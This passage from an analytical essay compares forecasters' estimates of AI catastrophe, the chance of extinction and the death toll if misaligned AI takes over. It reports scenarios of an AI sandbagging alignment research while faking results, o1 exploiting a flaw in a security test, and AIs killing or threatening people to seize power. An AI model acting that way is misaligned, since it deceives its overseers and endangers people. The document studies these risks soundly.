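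Alexander reaches 50% by weighing reasons for worry against reasons for hope. Values like ours are a tiny fraction of all possible value systems, so AI will probably end up with different ones, and many current systems already cheat to earn reward. But language models seem surprisingly friendly and seem to have learned what humans value. Developers can use that knowledge by having AI judge the behavior of the AI they are training. Alexander also takes some hope from research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it worse in many others. If bad behaviors are linked, good ones may be too, and training on a few kinds of good behavior could produce the rest.

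The drop from 50% to 20% depends on whether an AI that could solve the alignment problem for us arrives before any AI that could bring about the point of no return. Alexander suggests that the dumbest AI able to solve the problem might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since developers could run millions of copies for what would amount to centuries of work.

Alexander sees two main ways to lose this race. Alignment is partly a philosophical problem, unlike the tasks with plentiful data and clear answers that companies train AI to do, so AI might learn to automate the economy first. A misaligned AI might also "sandbag", pretending to work on alignment while failing on purpose. He thinks sandbagging would be harder than it sounds. A misaligned AI would want its successor to share its goals, so it would have to do good alignment research in secret while giving humans fake results,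 and developers could plausibly catch it.

He doesn't much trust his own optimism. He is more hopeful about alignment than most people who think about AI safety, and he suspects this is because he doesn't understand the techniques well enough to see their flaws. He gives about equal weight to the view of most alignment specialists and to the opposing view, which is held by most AI experts in general and the public, and supported by common sense.

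### 44% or 20%

The last two of the three probabilities can be combined into exclusive outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first AIs past the point of no return eliminate humanity | given directly | 20% |
| Permanent loss of human potential in some other way | 0.8 × 0.3 | 24% |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.7 | 56% |

In the first row, wanting to eliminate humanity counts as doing it, which is reasonable given how Alexander defines the point of no return. The 30% is conditional on the first AIs not eliminating humanity, so it applies to only 80% of futures, which makes it 24% overall. Adding the 20% from the first kind of loss gives a total of 44%.

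Yet Alexander states his p(doom) as 20%, less than half of this total. He doesn't define "doom" in the post, but other passages suggest that he means AI killing everyone. He compares his "p(doom) from AI" with the risk of humanity destroying itself with biological or nuclear weapons during a long pause in AI development. He also calls dictatorship a "sub-existential" catastrophe, although his 30% includes AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values. So his p(doom) appears to cover only the first row of the table and to leave out the other 24 percentage points of existential catastrophe.

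The 20% is also a rounded figure. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger, his p(doom) should fall from 20% to 12%. He gives two reasons for keeping it at 20%. First, pauses are more likely in worlds that would have gone fairly well anyway, because slower progress and early scares make both a pause and successful alignment more likely. Second, a pause would mostly delay the danger, maybe for centuries, which doesn't lower a p(doom) with no end date.

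He thinks the true figure is probably a few points above 20% if there is no pause, and a few points below it once he allows for the chance of one. He rounds both to 20%, partly because people get annoyed by a number like 18%. He admits that he may be too attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low. (In 2023 he had said 33%.)

The chain can also show how much difference safety work makes. If corporations follow only normal incentives, the 20% becomes 50%, and the chance of permanent loss of any kind is 50% + (0.5 × 30%) = 65%. Safety efforts beyond those incentives therefore reduce the chance that AI eliminates humanity by 30 points but reduce the total by only 21, from 65% to 44%. The other 9 points are futures in which safety work prevents extinction but humanity loses its potential some other way. This assumes that the 30% is the same in both cases. Alexander doesn't say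 whether it would be, and better alignment should at least reduce the part that comes from partially misaligned AI.

The chain can't give a probability of AI takeover. Futures in which AI systems seize control but let most people live would fall within the 24%, along with human dictatorships and nuclear war, and Alexander doesn't divide that figure further.

### Utopia in 2100

Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the world in 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it, and a 20% chance that it looks like utopia to us as well. The 40% includes the 20%, and the rest covers futures that would delight their inhabitants but disappoint us, such as a society that keeps everyone very happy with entertainment but gives up important parts of the human condition.

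His argument for the 40% has three conditions: AI doesn't kill us, no permanent dictatorship forms, and no permanent underclass forms. A rough calculation from his other figures gives a similar number. The 56% of futures with no permanent loss meet the first two conditions, and he gives a 20% chance of an AI-related underclass that lasts more than a generation. If that chance is the same within the 56%, then 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 45% of futures meet all three conditions.

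There are two problems with concluding from the 40% and 44% figures that the other 16% of futures are neither utopia nor disaster.

The first is timing, since the utopia figures describe the year 2100 and the 44% has no end date. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI comes after 2045 and a 25% chance that the gap between AGI and the point of no return lasts more than 50 years. If these are independent, there is a 6% chance that both happen, which would put the point of no return after 2095. Other combinations, such as AGI in 2040 and a gap of 70 years, raise the chance of a point of no return that late. In these cases, people in 2100 might be living very well and still be heading for one of the disasters in the 44%.

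The second is that the same future could count in both totals. A world of permanent, shallow contentment might look like utopia to its inhabitants and also count as a permanent curtailment of human potential. If all the disappointing utopias (20%) also belonged in the 44%, the two totals together would cover 44% + 40% − 20% = 64% of futures, leaving 36% for everything else. Alexander doesn't say how he would classify the disappointing utopias.

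Alexander also gives a 66% chance that the singularity, the period in which AI transforms the world, is closely connected to our universe being a simulation. If so, he says, knowing what the simulators want would predict at least some of these events better than normal forecasting could. This could undermine his other estimates, but he lists it last and doesn't adjust them for it. Ngo, by contrast, reduced all his other figures to make room for the futures he couldn't classify. Reducing Alexander's 44% in the same way, by the full 66%, would leave 15%. That reduction would be too large, since he claims only that normal forecasting would do worse on some of the events, but it shows how much an estimate can change depending on whether the forecaster subtracts this kind of doubt or only mentions it.

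Alexander invited readers to fill in their own numbers for the same questions and promised to report the results within a few weeks. He does not appear to have published them as of early December 2026.

### Soares's seven bins

Soares published his breakdown in 2022, before the other three. Rob Bensinger, who put the final text together from a shorter draft by Soares and from their conversations, came up with many of the categories. He asked Soares to sort futures into seven bins according to how good they were. The bins describe the whole part of the universe that Earth's descendants could ever reach, up to the borders of any alien civilization strong enough to defend itself:

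| Bin | What the future is like |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | It achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | It loses more than 5% of that value, but is at least as good as a universe full of glorious human civilizations, with richer lives and far less pointless misfortune than today |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as a universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
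| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares gave a separate set of probabilities for each of four scenarios. In the first, humans solve every problem in aiming artificial superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, humans never develop advanced AI or greatly increase their own intelligence. Soares found this so implausible that, for this scenario, he assumed we were in a simulation whose operators kept stopping us. In the third, aliens who have solved their own alignment problem arrive tomorrow and take over. In the fourth, humans build and deploy superintelligent AI that is not aligned with what they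 would ideally want.

If humans solve alignment in this full sense, Soares gives essentially a 100% chance of Strong Utopia. If they deploy misaligned superintelligence, he gives about a 90% chance of a universe that mostly lacks conscious experience and about a 10% chance of one with some positive value overall. For the 90% case, he usually pictures a universe that a machine fills with tiny molecular squiggles because training accidentally gave it that goal. He puts the probability of Strong Dystopia at about zero in every scenario, since he doesn't expect anyone to actively work against human values.

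Soares stated his estimates as odds. A good example is a variation on the second scenario, in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens or alien AI ever overrun them. His odds, from Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia, are 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : ~0, where "~0" means a probability above zero but below 0.5%. To turn odds into probabilities, divide each number by their sum, which is 73:

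| Bin | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 10 | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | 50 | 68% |
| Pretty Good | 2 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | 5 | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | 5 | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | 1 | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | ~0 | ~0% |

Soares thinks that ordinary humans, left alone forever, would have an 82% chance of reaching some kind of utopia, which he notes is much less cynical than what he hears from people around him. But he doesn't expect them to be left alone. Without superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humanity, a 30% chance that misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control. Human-run utopias would therefore make up 0.2 × 82% = 16% of futures without superintelligence. Any other utopias would have to come from the aliens or their AI.

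Soares describes all these numbers as rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. He published them because they gave readers a little more information than words like "unlikely".

### Why the grid has no row for extinction

Takeover by misaligned AI is one of the four scenarios that the probabilities are conditional on, not one of the seven bins, so it has no probability of its own. Extinction is neither a scenario nor a bin, because the bins measure how much value the universe contains, regardless of who is alive.

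A future without humans could fall into almost any of Soares's bins. If AI kills everyone and makes squiggles, the result is Unconscious Meh. If humanity chooses over thousands of years to turn itself into wiser and happier minds, no biological humans may be left, but Soares might well call it a Strong Utopia. He thinks our descendants should greatly improve on human brains and perhaps replace them with a new sort of mind. Humans could also survive in a very bad bin. If a misaligned AI kept a million people comfortable on Earth and turned every other reachable galaxy into squiggles, the universe would still be close to worthless.

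In practice, Soares expects misaligned superintelligence to kill literally everyone. Extinction is the headline claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he later wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). But his 90% for a mostly unconscious universe depends heavily on his views about consciousness, and it is not an estimate of the chance that people die.

Soares thinks human consciousness is probably an accident of our evolutionary history, which AI training is unlikely to repeat. If developers produced hundreds of random, unrelated superintelligent systems, he gives a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. He says that if consciousness turned out to be very common, he could see more worlds in which misaligned AI produced something good. Someone who agreed with him that AI would kill everyone, but thought most advanced AI would be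 conscious, could move much of the 90% into Conscious Meh or higher without changing the forecast death toll.

The bins also depend on the forecaster's values. One reader started filling in the grid but gave up, unsure whose values to use, and was told to use their own judgment of which outcomes would be better or worse. That makes the grid easy to fill in, but the results are hard to compare because two people can expect exactly the same events and put them in different bins.

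The word "utopia" can mislead, because a future that achieved only a tenth of its potential would be an existential catastrophe but could still be a Weak Utopia if that potential were large enough. Soares takes roughly this view of a universe run by ordinary humans forever. He gives it an 82% chance of utopia but says it would still be a huge tragedy compared with how good things could be.

Readers also can't calculate a p(doom) from the grid alone, because Soares didn't assign probabilities to the four scenarios. For example, a reader might accept his estimates and assign a 60% chance to misaligned superintelligence and a 40% chance to the fully aligned kind. That reader should expect Strong Utopia with a probability of 40% and a mostly unconscious universe with a probability of 0.6 × 90% = 54%, leaving 6% for futures of some positive value. Soares was pessimistic about humanity solving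 alignment, so his own split would have been much worse than 60/40.

### Whether solved alignment guarantees utopia

One reader objected that the 100% for Strong Utopia was true by definition, since Soares was in effect asking how likely a good outcome was, given a machine that creates good outcomes. Another participant agreed that most people would probably accept the 100%, and said any disagreement would mostly come from how they defined words like "ideally" and "problems". The question was still useful as a baseline for the other scenarios. The misaligned scenario left more room for real disagreement, because an AI that fell short of what humans wanted could do something quite similar to it or something wildly different.

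A more practical objection is that AI developers usually mean something much narrower by alignment. They train a system to do what its user asks, helpfully and without causing a catastrophe. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do this, and they can fairly easily collect examples of well-written poems or working programs. Examples of a just society are much harder to collect, and fewer customers would pay for them. A world full of obedient AI could avoid takeover and still neglect animal suffering, mistreat digital minds or fight terrible wars, because nobody had asked the AI to prevent these things.

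Even an AI that could work out humanity's ideal values would have to convince the people in charge to adopt them. Many people in medieval Europe would have refused to accept homosexuality, even if enough reflection would have changed their minds. Present-day leaders may have similar blind spots. An AI persuasive enough to convince them might also be able to deceive them, and they would have trouble telling which it was doing.

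The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Better Futures*. Many people who want the future to go well try to prevent futures with roughly zero value, such as human extinction or a misaligned takeover. MacAskill instead explores how to make the futures in which people survive truly great. In Soares's terms, this would mean shifting probability from Pretty Good to Strong Utopia, which would be pointless if every future without extinction or takeover were already a Strong Utopia.

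Soares can accept most of this, because his first scenario requires far more than obedient AI. What he calls the "easy" alignment problem is aiming an AI at one limited task, stopping dangerous AI from spreading while humanity gets better organized. The "hard" problem is aiming AI at anything people might want, including open-ended goals that are difficult to specify. He wants to solve the easy problem mainly to give people as much time as they need for the hard one. He also thinks an aligned AI might set up some guardrails and then hand many of the choices about the future back to humans.

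The 100% applies only after people have solved the hard problem. If they have solved only the easy one, the outcome doesn't clearly belong to any of the four scenarios, since AI can't yet give people what they would ideally want but hasn't taken control from them either. Soares's grid has no probabilities for this outcome, which is roughly the one where companies succeed at making AI that does what it is told.

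## How many people die if AI takes over

Soares expects that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, while Ngo thought many people would still live reasonably well in about half of takeovers. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%, which implies that a takeover would have roughly an even chance of killing most people.

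Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published a detailed estimate of the death toll in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He gave a takeover by misaligned AI a 25% chance of causing human extinction and estimated that it would kill about 50% of people on average. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He wrote them to explain why he expected many more deaths than someone else did, but they soon became part of the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which predicts many more than he does.

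### What counts as takeover, death and extinction

In his notes, Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all the power of any civilization that began on Earth. He excludes systems that some other group of humans controls, and futures in which digital minds descended from humans hold a significant share of power. He also excludes power that AI systems gain by paying people or trading with them, as long as the systems largely keep their side of the deals.

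Suppose people gradually sell control of the economy to AI systems that honor every contract, and those systems end up governing the world while caring little about humans. This would be an AI takeover in the broader sense, but not in Greenblatt's. People would be fairly likely to survive such a handover, so excluding it should raise the share of takeovers that kill people.

His definition of death includes changing people so much without their informed consent that they become extremely different, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. It also includes uploading, which means scanning a person's brain and running it on a computer, unless the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection.

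Extinction means that the takeover causes every human in the universe to be dead in this sense within 300 years. Greenblatt doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something inhuman. The 300-year limit is much longer than the ten years in Christiano's breakdown, so it would include a takeover that slowly made the planet uninhabitable. People whom an AI kept alive in misery would generally count as survivors, so a lower death toll doesn't always mean a better outcome.

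### Why survival might be cheap

Industrial expansion is the largest source of extinction risk in Greenblatt's calculation. AI systems with all the power might build industry so fast that they boil the oceans, or take apart living things and eventually the planet for energy and materials. If they had no reason to keep people alive, he thinks everyone would die as a by-product.

However, an AI might need only a very weak reason to keep people alive. Nearly all the resources an advanced AI could ever use are outside the solar system, and the main drawback of saving people is delay. Because the universe is expanding, an AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources the AI systems eventually have by well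 under a billionth.

He explained how this might work in the comments on the forum copy of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. The AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume. Leaving the Earth itself habitable would mean a longer delay, but probably less than a year, and he estimated that this would lose the AI around a billionth of all resources. Giving the survivors a whole star a few decades later would use far fewer resources than the initial delay would lose.

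Christiano had made a similar estimate in 2023, in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that most societies would spend much more on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference about whether humans live or die would matter more than the resources.

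An AI might prefer to keep people alive because of its training. It might also keep them alive because someone else would reward it. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would trade for living humans. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties that can't communicate predict each other's behavior well enough to act as if they had made a deal. In Christiano's example, a civilization that kept control of its AI could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won a war against their creators, and then give resources to the ones that behave kindly. A real AI that had just won such a war couldn't be sure it wasn't in a simulation, so it might spare people.

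### From slight concern to a 15% chance of extinction

Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at 85%, whether it comes from their own preferences or from trade. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motivation isn't enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, so there is about a 70% chance that the motivation exists and is enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. It could fail in several ways:

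- **Impatience.** An AI that cares much more about the near future than the distant future might find even a month's delay too expensive. Greenblatt thinks most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from it and is more likely to accept a deal with humans.
- **Competition.** If several AI systems are racing to expand and can't coordinate, one that stops to save people could lose a substantial share of its resources to the others, even though the delay would cost them very little as a group.
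- **Neglect.** An AI might care slightly about people and never do anything about it. Humans and their organizations are very bad at carrying out tiny, cheap goals that have nothing to do with their other work. Greenblatt thinks an AI in the middle of a massive industrial expansion might do better.

He makes two small adjustments. He thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that AI systems are much more motivated to keep people alive, enough to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it. This would outweigh most of the problems above, so he lowers the 20% to about 15%. AI systems also might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

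Greenblatt doesn't explain how he split the 25%, but the 15% matches the chance that AI systems have no motivation to keep people alive, in which case he expects everyone to die. The other 10% could then be futures in which AI systems care slightly about people and save only some of them. If so, his estimate of extinction from industrial expansion depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that AI systems have at least some motivation to keep people alive.

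He expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average. Of that, 15 percentage points come from extinction, about 7 from futures in which a high fraction of people die but not everyone, and about 7 from futures with fewer deaths.

### Deaths from the takeover itself

AI systems might also want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so an AI might develop specific and unpleasant goals about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on goals less specific than the fate of the humans alive at the time. He gives this cause an 8% chance of killing many people and a 4% chance of killing everyone.

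The last cause is the takeover itself. An AI might kill people to improve its chances of winning or to keep its power afterwards, and earlier failed attempts could also kill many. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He thinks weaker AI would be more dangerous here because it would find it harder to ensure victory without killing people.

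Greenblatt based his fairly low estimate partly on human coups, which tend to kill only a small fraction of a country's population. Several readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and countries to trade with, while an AI might need neither. One argued that killing almost everyone would usually be an AI's best strategy because it would remove an intelligent opponent. Greenblatt replied that an AI could often gain control gradually, and that an early massacre might only provoke a stronger response. He also questioned how much an AI would improve its chances by killing 90% of people instead of 30%.

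Another reader suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war, because it would need only enough working robots, power sources and factories to rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear war would kill fewer than 25% of people, and the reader agreed that his own estimate had probably been much too high.

The three causes combine like this:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
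|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | Average of 25% killed, including extinction |
| All three | about 25% | About 35% of people die if there is no extinction |

If AI takes over, the chance of extinction comes to 15% + 4% + (0.85 × 5%) = 23%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 25% + (0.75 × 35%) = 51%.

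He doesn't show how he reached 35%, but his other figures support it. Industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction in 85% of futures. Deaths in those futures add about 14 percentage points to his overall estimate, so on average 14 / 0.85 = 16% of people die in them. The same calculation for the takeover itself gives 20 / 0.95 = 21%. If the two are independent, 0.84 × 0.79 = 66% of people survive both and 34% die. Active motives to kill would add a little more.

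### How Greenblatt's estimates moved

Greenblatt became slightly less optimistic while discussing the notes with readers. He gave a 35% chance that AI systems intrinsically care enough to keep people alive. He also gave a 75% chance that trade would be a strong enough incentive to do so, assuming AI systems cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25) = 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they were correlated. For example, if humans turned out not to care about rescuing other humans, that would be evidence against both. Complete overlap would reduce the combined chance to 75%, and the conditions on trade could reduce it further.

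He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of people to 35%, and the chance of something "effectively like extinction" to 25%. If this 25% replaces the original 15% for industrial expansion, the total chance of extinction rises to 25% + 4% + (0.75 × 5%) ≈ 33%.

That would return him to his 2023 estimate. Below Soares's post, he had given a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it killed that many, which also gives 33% for extinction. He later lowered the 50% to 20%, which put extinction below 20% too. His extinction estimate has fallen and then risen by more than ten percentage points, although the basic argument for expecting survivors has stayed the same.

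### Christiano's more violent takeovers

Christiano thought that a takeover was "more like a 50% than a 99%" risk of billions of deaths. His 50% is the chance that deaths reach the billions, whereas Greenblatt's 50% is the average share of people killed. A takeover that killed two billion people, about a quarter of humanity, would add its full probability to Christiano's figure but only a quarter of its probability to Greenblatt's.

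Researchers also worry about different causes of human death after an AI takeover. Christiano thought the most likely cause was conflict between powerful AI systems. Expanding a few days faster would barely change the total resources that AI systems could eventually gain, but it could decide which of them won. An AI at war might therefore destroy people's habitat or seize their resources, even if it would have spared them in peacetime.

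Weak AI systems might also kill many people during the takeover, for example by carrying out threats, or because they couldn't otherwise be sure that humans were harmless. Or AI systems might want something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data center. Christiano considered each of these scenarios more likely than one in which an AI didn't care about people at all and killed them for their resources.

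### The case that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would save humanity only if it wanted to, even if doing so took very few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky calculated that the Earth receives 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would therefore give up less than a billionth of the sunlight by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but he won't give it to a stranger just because he can afford to, and he would run out of money long before he had paid for every possible $77 request.

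Soares's post gives three reasons why a completely indifferent AI would kill people, any one of which could be enough. It could burn plants and animals for energy to get a faster start. If it surrounded or dismantled the Sun, the Earth would freeze even if the AI left the planet alone. And people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real threat to the first. Soares thinks killing humans would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough to prevent this.

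Yudkowsky doesn't expect developers to stop at an AI that is content with a small amount of energy and leaves the rest. They train AI to solve difficult problems, which rewards persistence. His example is o1, a model that OpenAI tested on a computer security challenge in 2024. The system it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found another flaw in the test setup, used it to launch a new copy of the system, and had that copy output the answer. A less persistent AI would be less profitable, and even if one company settled for it, another would build something more ambitious.

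*Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI probably won't care about people even slightly, and that it would have little practical use for them because humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI with billions of preferences, one of which leads it to spend a billionth of the universe's resources on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity ends the first time someone wishes for its destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. Or it might decide that nearly all life forms count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous animals.

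The AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for people. Humans who love nature might still use advanced technology to remove the parasites that torture other animals. An AI that liked humans might similarly want to edit them, and they might not like the result. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these futures as illustrations, but they expect that AI won't develop a useful kind of concern for people.

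This argument is strongest when the takeover itself counts as evidence. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. Developers who could make an AI care in this way could probably also have prevented a takeover, so if one happens, they probably also failed to make the AI care about people.

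### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano didn't dispute that a powerful and completely indifferent AI could kill everyone. He thought Soares had missed the real question of whether AI would be indifferent. Soares replied that he meant his post only to explain what indifference would lead to. He hadn't thought much about the ways people might survive, because he was mainly concerned with making the future of the whole universe wonderful.

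Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought it mattered whether a takeover would kill people. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. If a takeover would probably leave people alive, he thought it would be misleading to tell them they would almost certainly die, even if humanity lost nearly everything else. Soares denied misleading anyone. He allowed that an AI might store people's brain scans and sell them to aliens, but thought most people would still call that death.

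Christiano also disagreed that caring about people in the right way was such a narrow target. If humans tried to help another species and found that it hated their help, he thought they would normally try something else. They could tell that it didn't want to be murdered without having a complete theory of what it ideally wanted. Humans are the only example so far of minds this intelligent, and he believed they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on satisfying the preferences of weaker creatures.

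Soares wasn't convinced that humans cared about other creatures in this way. He expected people who met a young alien civilization to try to teach it friendship and change it to suit their own values. But the exchange made him somewhat more open to the possibility that AI would keep people alive and warp them. When asked to defend his view that such an AI would leave people dead, he wasn't sure whether his confidence would exceed 90%.

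One of Greenblatt's readers had a different objection, that an AI might slightly prefer a universe with humans to one without them, but still prefer an extra galaxy to saving humans. Even a billionth of its resources could include a whole galaxy, so saving people would take a lot of resources in absolute terms. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

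Greenblatt replied that by a small motivation he meant something stronger, that the AI would be willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources. He thought such concern was fairly natural, since even people who generally try to maximize total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not spare anyone. The reader thought that giving each goal a share of resources described humans and parliaments well but described AI trained to maximize reward poorly.

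Greenblatt's 85% therefore depends on a stronger condition than it seems to. The AI has to value human survival more than something else it could have had, and keep doing so as it becomes richer and more intelligent. His comparison with humans shows that a mind can have this kind of preference, but it is weak evidence about how often AI training produces one.

A reader on Redwood Research's site accepted the general argument but put the chance that AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave 1% to AI caring because of its training, another 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of the universe who had solved alignment, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. Like Soares, the reader thought a takeover probably wouldn't have happened if developers had managed to make AI care about people in the right way.

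Christiano could see an argument for putting the chance that AI would care a little as low as 50%, but not 10%. Keeping Greenblatt's 20% chance that slight concern isn't enough, these estimates lead to very different results:

| Chance of at least slight concern | Slight concern exists and is enough | No concern at all |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 68% | 15% |
| 50% (the lowest Christiano found plausible) | 40% | 50% |
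| 10–15% (Greenblatt's reader) | 8–12% | 85–90% |

The last row is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion if industrial expansion kills everyone whenever AI has no concern for people. Someone who accepts every other step of Greenblatt's calculation could still think that a takeover almost certainly means extinction.

### Levin's two peaks

John Clark Levin, who also writes about AI risk on LessWrong, responded to Greenblatt in 2026. He agreed with parts of the approach but thought that AI would probably cause either few deaths or near-total extinction. He gave these probabilities:

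- 29% that everyone dies, or that a tiny fraction of humans survive in zoo-like conditions without any power;
- 8% that superintelligence kills more than 1% but less than 99% of people;
- 63% that it kills less than 1%.

Levin thought people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil, and would either defeat the AI early or become enough of a threat that it exterminated them. Societies can also hold off a disaster for a long time and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. He loosely compared these outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share such as 35% or 50%.

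Levin also doubted that a rogue AI would calculate how many distant galaxies it would lose by saving people. When current AI systems defy humans, he said, they have usually slipped into a delusional or deliberately malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar problems might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so.

The argument about resistance works best for an AI that is only slightly stronger than humanity. Christiano thought a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion by spending less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI that advanced could defeat a human uprising without exterminating anyone. The airliner comparison is also weaker for a whole planet, because people in different places don't all face the same impact. Wars and plagues have often killed a large minority of a population.

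Levin's three probabilities cover all futures, including those without a takeover. He estimated that a takeover would kill 89% of people on average. He didn't show his working, but the figure follows if all the takeovers are in his first two groups, with almost everyone dying in the first and half of people dying on average in the second. The two groups have a combined probability of 37% and contribute 29 + 4 = 33 percentage points of deaths, and 33/37 is 89%.

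This assumes that any AI takeover kills at least 1% of people. If 5 of the 63 points in the last group were takeovers that killed almost no one, the average would fall to 33/42, or 79%. The same assumption means that Levin's second peak mostly disappears once a takeover has happened. He would then expect near-total extinction in 29/37, or 78%, of cases, and an intermediate death toll in the rest.

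William MacAskill is much more optimistic about humanity surviving. In a forum discussion of AI disempowering humanity, he put the chance that the species would continue past 2100 at perhaps 80% or more. He argued that humanity could survive if even a tiny fraction of AI systems cared a tiny amount about people, since present-day civilization uses only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources. But the species could survive even if AI killed 99% of people, which would leave 80 million alive in a world of eight billion.

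Two estimates can have the same expected share of people killed but different chances of extinction. An average of 50% could mean an even chance that everyone or nobody dies, which makes the chance of extinction 50%, or it could mean that exactly half of people are certain to die, which makes it zero. Greenblatt's estimate falls between these cases, because he expects extinction in 25% of takeovers and a substantial number of deaths in many of the others. Levin's average of 89% allows for up to a 78% chance of extinction, depending on how often a few people survive in the zoo.

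### One takeover risk, three extinction risks

The effect of these disagreements is easiest to see with a fixed chance of takeover. Using Christiano's 22% for everyone gives:

| Chance of extinction given takeover | Calculation | Chance of extinction through takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, Greenblatt's estimate | 0.22 × 0.25 | 5.5% |
| 50%, an even chance | 0.22 × 0.5 | 11% |
| Near 100%, Yudkowsky and Soares's view | 0.22 × about 1 | about 22% |

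The middle result matches Christiano's 11%, but his figure was for takeovers that kill most people within ten years, and some of those would leave survivors. Multiplying the 22% chance of takeover by Greenblatt's 50% expected share killed also gives 11%. Here, 11% is the average share of humanity that takeovers would kill across all futures, or 880 million out of eight billion people, even though the chance of extinction is only 5.5%.

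The same extinction estimate can also come from very different beliefs about takeover. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 22% and is certain it would kill everyone arrives at a 22% risk of extinction, as does someone who puts takeover at 88% and accepts Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction if it happens.

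## Bad futures in which AI does not take over

In his 2023 breakdown, Christiano gave a 46% probability of a ruined future. Slightly more than half of that comes from outcomes without an AI takeover, with 9% for most humans dying in some other way and 15% for ruin that leaves most people alive.

He includes war and terrorism in the 9%, which new technology could make more destructive. Both count whether they result directly from building AI or happen during the rapid change soon afterwards. He doesn't mention engineered disease, though a terrorist attack with a new pathogen would clearly belong here. Alexander lists engineered disease and nuclear war among the things that could go wrong on the way to superintelligence.

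Under the 15%, Christiano names people "driving ourselves crazy", permanent dystopias and unwise commitments. He gave each only a few words, but it isn't hard to think of examples:

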